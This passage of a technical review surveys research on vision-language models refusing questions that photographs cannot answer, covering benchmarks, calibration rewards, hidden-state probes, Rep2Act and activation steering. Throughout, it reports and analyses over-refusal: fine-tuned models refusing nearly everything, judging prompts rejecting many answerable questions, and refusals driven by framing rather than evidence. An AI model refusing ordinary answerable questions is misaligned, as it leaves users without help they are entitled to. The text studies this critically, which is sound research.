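More than half of the gap between unknown and known questions existed before training, though the paper describes the gap after training as proof that the model has internalised its limits. Training raised the figure by 0.17 on unknown questions and by 0.12 on known ones, so most of the change was a general shift towards refusing. The paper also reports perplexity, which adds no information because it is the exponential of the same numbers with their signs reversed. The averages do not show how much the two groups of questions overlap.

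Even selective refusal might reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, sampled 30 answers per question and trained a separate detector to predict when Qwen-VL-Chat needs a web search. A yes-or-no version of the detector sent 90 to 99% of the questions in the most knowledge-heavy test sets to search. A version that predicts a score was more selective. On a mixed test set, it sent 49% of the questions to search, and the model's answers scored 39.9 out of 100, compared with 38.6 when every question was sent to search and 34.4 when none were.

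The same detector also worked for models whose answers it had never been trained on, raising the score of Qwen-VL-Max, a stronger model, from 46.5 to 51.1. A detector trained on human labels raised it to 52.1 with fewer searches. These detectors must largely have learned which questions need outside help, whichever model is answering. A model trained on Visual-Idk could likewise learn, for instance, that questions about the architects of obscure buildings are usually too hard. It could usefully refuse such questions without detecting anything about its own processing.

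*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better test of selectivity, the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors. As in QL-Bench, researchers ask the refused questions again without the option to refuse. They then estimate the correlation by assuming a statistical form called a Gaussian copula. In tests with text-only models, prompts that greatly changed how often a model refused had little effect on the index.

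Song and colleagues do not publish the counts needed to calculate the index, but Sun and colleagues do for their low-level questions. The index for their model rises from roughly 0.4 before training, based on only about 27 refusals, to 0.8 afterwards. The score after training would still be about 0.7 if the model had guessed at random on the yes-or-no and "what" questions it refused. GPT-4o's score is about 0.2. By this measure, the training made refusals more selective as well as more frequent, though photographs shared between the training and test data may have inflated the result.

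Models that refuse more often do not always refuse more selectively. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 questions that the accompanying pictures could not answer. Fine-tuning and ORPO raised refusal from 14–35% to 84–95%, but up to a third of a model's responses mixed refusal with an attempted answer. Without training, an instruction to refuse when evidence was lacking raised refusal by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the instruction's position in the prompt. None of the trained models refused to describe a picture, but this is an easy check because a description can leave out uncertain details. The experiment did not include specific questions that the pictures could answer, where over-refusal is more likely.

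### Stating confidence instead of refusing

A model that states how sure it is can warn the user and still answer. *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT to add a phrase such as "I'm uncertain about this" or "with total certainty" to each sentence of its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model mistakes a drum for a shield and reasons confidently to a wrong conclusion. Expressing doubt at the first step could have prevented this.

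They first fine-tuned the model on its own sentences, with phrases chosen according to its token probabilities and how well each sentence matched the image. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct sentences, for confidence that matches correctness and for confidence that matches the model's token probabilities. The second of these rewards, for a single sentence, is

$$R = 1 - 2(\text{correct} - \text{confidence})^2$$

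where "correct" is 1 or 0. If a sentence has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.52 on average and stating complete certainty earns 0.2. The model does best by stating the true probability.

On A-OKVQA, the trained model answered 83.5% of questions correctly, compared with 78.8% for the best competing method, so greater caution did not reduce accuracy here. Part of the gain came from rewarding agreement with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.316, lower than the best competitor's 0.345 but still large enough that the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

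He and colleagues report larger gains on their own measure, including for sentences that describe the picture. The measure is the average distance between the stated confidence and 1 for a right sentence or 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Unlike the reward, it favours overconfidence. For sentences that are right 60% of the time, stating 60% confidence scores 0.48, while stating complete certainty scores 0.40.

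### Rewarding refusal on ambiguous pictures

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward refusal when a picture is ambiguous, such as one of unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or an illicit drug. The model describes the picture, judges whether the description is enough to act on, and then responds. A small reward model scores each step separately. If the description is accurate but the judgement is too confident, it marks the description as right and both the judgement and the response based on it as wrong.

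This separation is useful for low-level perception. In one training example, the question is which baseball team is playing, and the description wrongly calls a clear photograph too blurry to read. The description and the final refusal count as errors, but the judgement between them counts as correct because it follows from the description. Rewarding only the final response would not reveal where the mistake was.

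After this training, Qwen 3.5 2B refused to commit to an answer on 91% of ambiguous pictures, up from 22%. On clear, harmless pictures, its refusals rose from 0.3% to 4.8%. Training with a reward model that scored only the final response produced fewer refusals on ambiguous pictures (72.5%) and more on clear ones (11.7%). Gemma 4 E4B's refusals on ambiguous pictures rose less, from 12% to 39%.

However, the ambiguous and clear pictures came from different benchmarks. The ambiguous ones came from a safety test that places harmful intent in images, so the model may have responded partly to the type of request. GPT-5.4 both helped select the ambiguous pictures and judged the responses, and Reddy and colleagues did not check either step against human judgements.

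Reddy and colleagues' definition of ambiguity covers missing evidence but not a model's lack of ability, so their method does not test which clear pictures a particular model misreads. They also discuss VL-Calibration, another 2026 method, which rewards a model when its confidence matches its correctness but has it answer every time. They criticise an earlier method, CSP, for adding noise to the main object in training images, because a model then learns to link confidence to damaged pixels instead of ambiguous content. A user would want that link, however, when asking about a blurred number plate.

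A refusal is more helpful if the user can tell from it what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a text-only model to refuse first and then either ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. For a question about a photograph, the equivalent could be a request for a closer crop.

### Applying the method to blur

None of these methods seems to reward refusal on questions about blur or noise. Visual-Idk excludes unclear photographs so that errors on it reflect missing knowledge. This does not fully separate missing knowledge from poor perception, because LLaVA may fail to recognise a building in a photograph that the stronger model rates as clear.

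Developers could ask a model ten times whether a flower is in focus and count the correct answers, but the count would be misleading if the model gives the same answer for every picture. Before fine-tuning, mPLUG-Owl2 called nearly every distorted picture blurred. Asked repeatedly, it would be right almost every time about a blurred picture and almost never about a noisy one. Developers would then class the question about the blurred picture as known and the one about the noisy picture as unknown, although the model answers both in the same way.

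Training would then reward "blur" for the first picture and "I don't know" for the second. To give both answers, the model would have to learn to tell blurred pictures from noisy ones, and if it can do that, it could learn to answer "noise" instead of refusing. Refusal is the better target only where the model cannot learn the distinction. Developers could find these cases by first training the model on the right answers and then testing it on new photographs, each in a sharp and an artificially blurred version. A question would count as known only if the model is usually right about both versions.

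## What a model detects internally but does not say

A model that answers an unanswerable question about a photograph may have failed to detect that the evidence is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the reply alone, so they also examine the numbers the model computes before it replies, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did in *Mirage Probes* for the same problem with missing images.

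He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, studied questions that come with a photograph but need a detail it lacks. One asks for the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and too out of focus to read.

### Refusal benchmarks that leak the answer

A test of this kind is informative only if neither the question nor the photograph alone reveals whether the question can be answered. He and Chen checked three earlier benchmarks by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the text or the picture and training a small classifier on its internal states to pick out the unanswerable items. On MM-UPD, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the classifier was right 90% of the time from the text alone. Many of the unanswerable items were made by deleting the correct option, and on those the classifier reached 99.8%. In TUBench, the clues are in the pictures. Some tables have blanked-out cells, and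 a classifier that never saw the question correctly classified 99.7% of the table problems. The third benchmark, UNK-VQA, contains very few such clues. The classifier scored 54% from the text, the same as it would get by calling every question unanswerable.

A model could therefore do well on some of these tests without checking the picture against the question. He and Chen built a benchmark, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), to prevent this.

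1. A large model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote questions about unedited photographs and explained why each was answerable or not. An initial check left 30,386 questions.
2. A classifier that saw only the questions tried to predict which were answerable. He and Chen kept roughly the third on which it did worst, 8,357 questions, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable.
3. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared those 4,066 with the photographs and confirmed 926. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions and set aside 300 of the 1,852 for testing.

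A human expert checked 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93. In 52% of the unanswerable questions the relevant detail is too small or low in resolution, in 44% something hides it, and in 11% the text is unreadable. These percentages overlap because a question can be unanswerable for several reasons.

On the finished test set, classifiers that saw only the text or only the picture did no better than guessing, but each had only about 240 questions to learn from. A strong clue would still have shown up, as one did among TUBench's 400 table problems, but the classifiers could have missed a weak one.

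### Asked to answer or asked to judge

He and Chen first asked eleven models each test question directly. They then asked whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The table shows how often the models declined or answered "no".

| Model | Bare question: unanswerable | Bare question: answerable | Judging: unanswerable | Judging: answerable |
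|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 13.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 23.3% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 14.6% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 11.9% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

When simply asked a question, the open models rarely refused, and they never refused one that was answerable. They behaved as if refusing required overwhelming evidence.

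The judging prompt made the models identify far more of the unanswerable questions but also reject answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most extreme, rejecting almost all the unanswerable questions and most of the answerable ones. The open models judged 77.6% of the questions correctly and the closed ones 81.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models can detect missing evidence much of the time, but some of the jump from 16% to 95% comes from a greater readiness to say "no".

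The test has two other limitations. Qwen3.6-27B had confirmed that each unanswerable question could not be answered, which partly guarantees its own high score and may favour related models. The three closed models are small members of their families, so the strongest current models might behave differently.

Given the bare question, the four Qwen models refused 67 to 71% of the unanswerable questions about location but at most 13% of those about counting. Suhas and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Gemma, which the format of the prompt might explain. But VAD-R's bare questions prescribe no format, so questions that begin "How many" seem to make refusal less likely on their own.

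### A signal before the first word

To look inside the models, He and Chen recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They averaged these vectors over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones, and drew a line from one average to the other. The position of a new question $x$ along this line is its answerability score:

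$$z(x) = \frac{(h(x) - c) \cdot \hat{d}}{\sigma}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state, $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages, $\hat{d}$ is a unit vector pointing towards the answerable side, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. This very simple linear probe classifies a question as answerable when the score is positive.

He and Chen measure how well the score separates answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 50%. They took the line from the judging prompts and applied it to hidden states recorded when Qwen2.5-VL-3B received only the question. The AUROC was 90%, compared with 92% for states recorded during judging. For the 7B model, both figures were about 94%. The hidden states therefore separate the questions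 almost as well when the model isn't asked to judge them, yet the 3B model still answers 87% of the unanswerable ones.

A probe shows that information is present, but not what the information is or whether the model uses it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many errors come from evidence that a model encodes but fails to use. It warns that a probe can succeed by relying on spurious cues and can also miss a signal that is there. He and Chen's line might represent something simpler than answerability, such as how small or distant the named object looks. This is possible even though the line carries over between prompts, because both prompts contain the same kinds of question and photograph.

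*To See or To Please* (2026) reports an even clearer separation for missing images. In nine models, linear probes told blank pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, and in eight of them the probes reached that accuracy at the first layer. The paper concludes that a failure to detect the blank picture does not explain invented answers. The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a blank picture produces very different visual tokens from a photograph. Almost any computation on those tokens will give different results, whether or not the difference affects whether the model refuses to answer. Distinguishing ordinary photographs that show enough detail to answer a question from those that don't is much harder, so the VAD-R result is more informative.

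### Making the model decide first

He and Chen suggest, but did not test, that the signal has so little effect on replies because training mostly rewards answering, much as grading rewards guessing. Their first remedy was to train the 3B model to have the same answerability score when given a bare question as it had when judging. This improved only slightly on ordinary fine-tuning (77.3% compared with 76.7%). Changing the prompt shifts the hidden states about nine times as far at right angles to the line as along it, so matching the scores leaves most of the difference in place.

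Their second remedy, Rep2Act (representation to action), makes the model start its reply with a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by an answer or a refusal. The training has three parts besides the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

The first is a routing head, a small classifier that averages the hidden states from the later layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The decision can then be based directly on the internal signal.

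The second is a margin loss on the scores $v_A$ and $v_U$ that the model itself gives to the two tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - s\,(v_A - v_U)\big)$$

The sign $s$ is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and He and Chen set the margin $\gamma$ to 1. Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and U a score of 1.5 for the unreadable billboard. The loss is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when U leads by at least 1. Penalising even a narrow lead for the correct token pushes the model towards clear decisions.

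The third part keeps the rest of the reply consistent with the decision, since a model could write U and then read out a number anyway. For each training example, the method computes the probability of the correct reasoning and answer twice, once after the right token and once after the wrong one. Let $g$ be the average gain in log-probability per token from having the right one. The contrastive loss is

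$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = \max(0,\; \delta - g)$$

with $\delta = 0.1$, so the model has to make the correct text noticeably more probable after the correct decision. When the trained model meets a new question, Rep2Act takes a weighted average of the routing head's probability and the one implied by the token scores, and inserts whichever token wins.

On VAD-R, action accuracy rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. Action accuracy is the share of questions that a model correctly chose to answer or refuse, whether or not its answers were correct. The 3B model now refused 86% of the unanswerable questions, but also 13% of the answerable ones, up from none.

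Without the margin and contrastive losses, action accuracy was 73%. Either loss alone raised it to about 78%, and both together raised it by 13 points. With the margin loss alone, 11% of replies contradicted the model's decision token, while with both losses fewer than 1% did. Each condition had only 300 test questions, so the five-point differences are uncertain, but the 13-point gain is too large to be sampling error.

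The untrained model with the judging prompt is a fairer baseline. It was right on 74.7% of the questions at 3B and 83.4% at 7B, so training added about 12 and 5 points. LVLM-LP, an earlier method by other researchers, decides whether to answer without retraining the model. It fits a simple classifier to the scores that the unmodified model gives to its possible first tokens. At 7B it classified 87.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for Rep2Act. Its explanations are weaker. It forces the reply to begin with an apology and lets the untrained model complete the sentence. For the billboard question, the 3B model then wrote that there was no billboard, while Rep2Act's reply correctly attributed the problem to distance and focus.

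He and Chen also report that scores on three general tests fell by no more than 0.64 points. They switched off the routing head for those tests, so the figures do not measure how often the full method would refuse ordinary questions.

### Does Rep2Act generalise?

He and Chen's action accuracies for the 3B model give little support to their claim that the method generalises effectively to unfamiliar data. The second column shows the score from answering every question or refusing every question, whichever is higher.

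| Benchmark | Same treatment for all | Before training | Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 50.0% | 56.7% | 86.3% |
| TUBench | 51.1% | 53.3% | 56.8% |
| UNK-VQA | 53.8% | 50.6% | 55.4% |

On UNK-VQA, the trained model beat a policy of refusing everything by less than two points. The AUROC of its decisions fell from 93% on VAD-R to about 57% on both outside benchmarks.

The claim rests more on a second evaluation, which used TUBench's official prompts. Rep2Act's average F1 score was 53.3%, compared with 37.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 52.2% for GPT-4o. F1 here measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions, but a model that refused every question would score about 65%, higher than any model in the comparison. Rep2Act's accuracy was 64.9%, below GPT-4o's 66.7%. Training raised accuracy from the original 3B model's 59.2%, but the largest gain in F1 was on the table problems, where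 blanked cells show that a question is unanswerable. On general visual questions, the closest match to VAD-R, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

The outside benchmarks may partly explain the weak transfer. TUBench includes code and geometry that look nothing like the training photographs, and every 3B method that He and Chen tried on UNK-VQA did little better than guessing. Still, if training had connected a general sense of missing evidence to the model's replies, some of the improvement should have carried over to edited photographs. The model more probably learned to recognise only the kinds of gap that VAD-R contains.

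### Changing refusal without improving detection

Refusal can also rise without any change in what a model detects. The clearest evidence comes from *MoHoBench*, by Zhu, Duan and colleagues, which supplied the 900 questions in the study by Suresh and colleagues. It contains 12,158 questions that cannot be answered from a picture. Some need outside context, such as why elephants have gathered at a waterhole, and some rest on a false premise, such as how the same elephants keep warm in a blizzard. Others are vague or ask for a subjective judgement. The 28 models tested refused to answer 21.3% of the questions on average. The rate is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. It is also debatable whether models should refuse some of the subjective questions, such as whether a photograph evokes the interconnectedness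 of living things.

Zhu and colleagues then trained three models to refuse. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 29% to 99%, but the score for how well it justified its refusals fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, close to the range for giving no reason. DPO raised the refusal rate less, to 83%, and the score fell only to 6.2. The fine-tuned model's low score suggests that it had not learned to recognise the missing evidence, because it should then have been able to name it.

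Instructions can also raise refusals, even when they don't mention missing evidence. Suresh and colleagues found that refusals rose in all three of their models when the instruction said only to refuse requests that "should not be answered". Placed before the question, this instruction raised refusals by 41 points in the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, compared with 27 points for the instruction about missing evidence. An instruction about harmful requests, which did not apply to any of the questions, changed refusals by between −2 and +13 points. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or refused on 14 to 24% of the items. Much of this behaviour depends on how the request is framed, as it does with missing images.

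They also changed the models' hidden states directly, a technique called activation steering. They averaged the hidden states for questions that a model had refused of its own accord, subtracted the average for those it had answered, and added a fixed amount of the resulting vector $v$ while the model was replying:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This raised refusals by 1 to 15 points across all the models and instructions. With no instruction or the evidence instruction, the refusal rate was 5 to 12 points higher than with a random vector or one built from shuffled labels, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The side effects seem mild. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. But on 2 to 5% of the questions, the models switched from refusing to answering.

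Unlike He and Chen's line, this vector was built only from unanswerable questions, so it separates those the model refused from those it should have refused but didn't. It shows that researchers can increase a model's tendency to refuse by intervening inside the model, but without answerable questions for comparison, it doesn't establish that this tendency tracks missing evidence.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) did include answerable questions. It steered LLaVA-1.6 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large learned set. The team looked for refusal features, which were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered, and for answering features, which showed the opposite pattern. While the model processes the prompt, the method strengthens three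 refusal features and weakens three answering features. A gate reduces the change when the refusal features are inactive, to keep the model from refusing answerable questions.

One feature separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. But the groups were defined partly by the model's own choices, so a feature that represents only the choice the model is about to make would separate them too.

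On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Hasanov and colleagues also tried adding a constant bonus to the score of the "Unanswerable" option for every question, which reached 38.0 at its best setting. Steering along ordinary hidden-state directions, without the autoencoder, reached 38.2. Favouring refusal equally on every question gives most of the benefit, and the search for special features makes refusals only slightly more selective.

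The effect of steering on MM-UPD results depended on why a question was unanswerable. The main measure counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version and declines the unsolvable one. Steering raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question did not fit the picture. When the right option was missing, steering reached only 30.2%, while rejecting answers to which the model had given a low probability reached 41.3%. Rejecting low-probability answers also did better on average across all three types of item, scoring 48.1% compared with 44.4% for steering.

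### Errors on questions that have an answer

All these studies concern missing evidence. VAD-R comes closest to low-level perception, since a model has to detect that a sign is too blurred to read before it can decline to answer. But its labels do not identify questions that the model lacks the ability to answer. If a model misjudges whether a flower is in focus, the question is still labeled answerable, so a probe trained on such labels should score it as answerable even though the reply is wrong.

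The untrained 3B model made many such errors on VAD-R. It answered all 150 answerable test questions, and the published scores imply that it got at least 40% of them wrong. He and Chen do not report whether its answerability score was lower on the questions it got wrong. If it was, the signal would also reflect missing ability.

Zhu and colleagues added two kinds of random noise to 250 MoHoBench images and repeated 1,000 questions with five models. Instead of prompting more refusals, the noise reduced them in every case, by 1 to 8 points. The researchers suspect that the models still extract fragments from a noisy picture and become overconfident. Another possibility is that noise hides the details that contradict a false premise in the question. Lowering the contrast had mixed effects on refusals, from a slight fall to a rise of 4 points.

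Some probes do address errors on answerable questions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures that contradict a familiar number, as a photograph of a five-legged dog would. When Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a probe could read the true count from an intermediate layer in 50% of cases for the 3B model and 62% for the 7B model. The familiar number became dominant in later layers. Refusing to answer in these cases would discard the correct count that the model had partway through.

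Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, trained probes to predict, before a model produced any tokens, whether it would hallucinate. For three of the eight models, the AUROC reached 0.93. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best predictor was the visual features alone, before the model combined them with the question, with an AUROC of about 0.79. Those features contain nothing about what the user asked, so the probe must be detecting images that tend to lead to hallucinations. This could be useful for blurred photographs, but it would not identify which of the model's statements about a photograph is wrong.

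Misreading text is the closest match to misjudging blur. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) trains small probes to detect when a model has misread the writing in a picture, so that the model can decline to answer. The probes use either hidden states averaged over the words of the answer or the attention from those words to each part of the input. Attention might also help detect mistakes about focus, since a model that calls a flower sharp while attending mainly to the hedge is probably answering about the wrong region.

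No probe of this kind seems to exist for a model's own errors about blur, noise or exposure. Researchers could train one to predict which of a model's answers about sharp and artificially blurred photographs are wrong. They would have to balance the data so that the answer "sharp" was wrong as often as the answer "blurred". Otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give.
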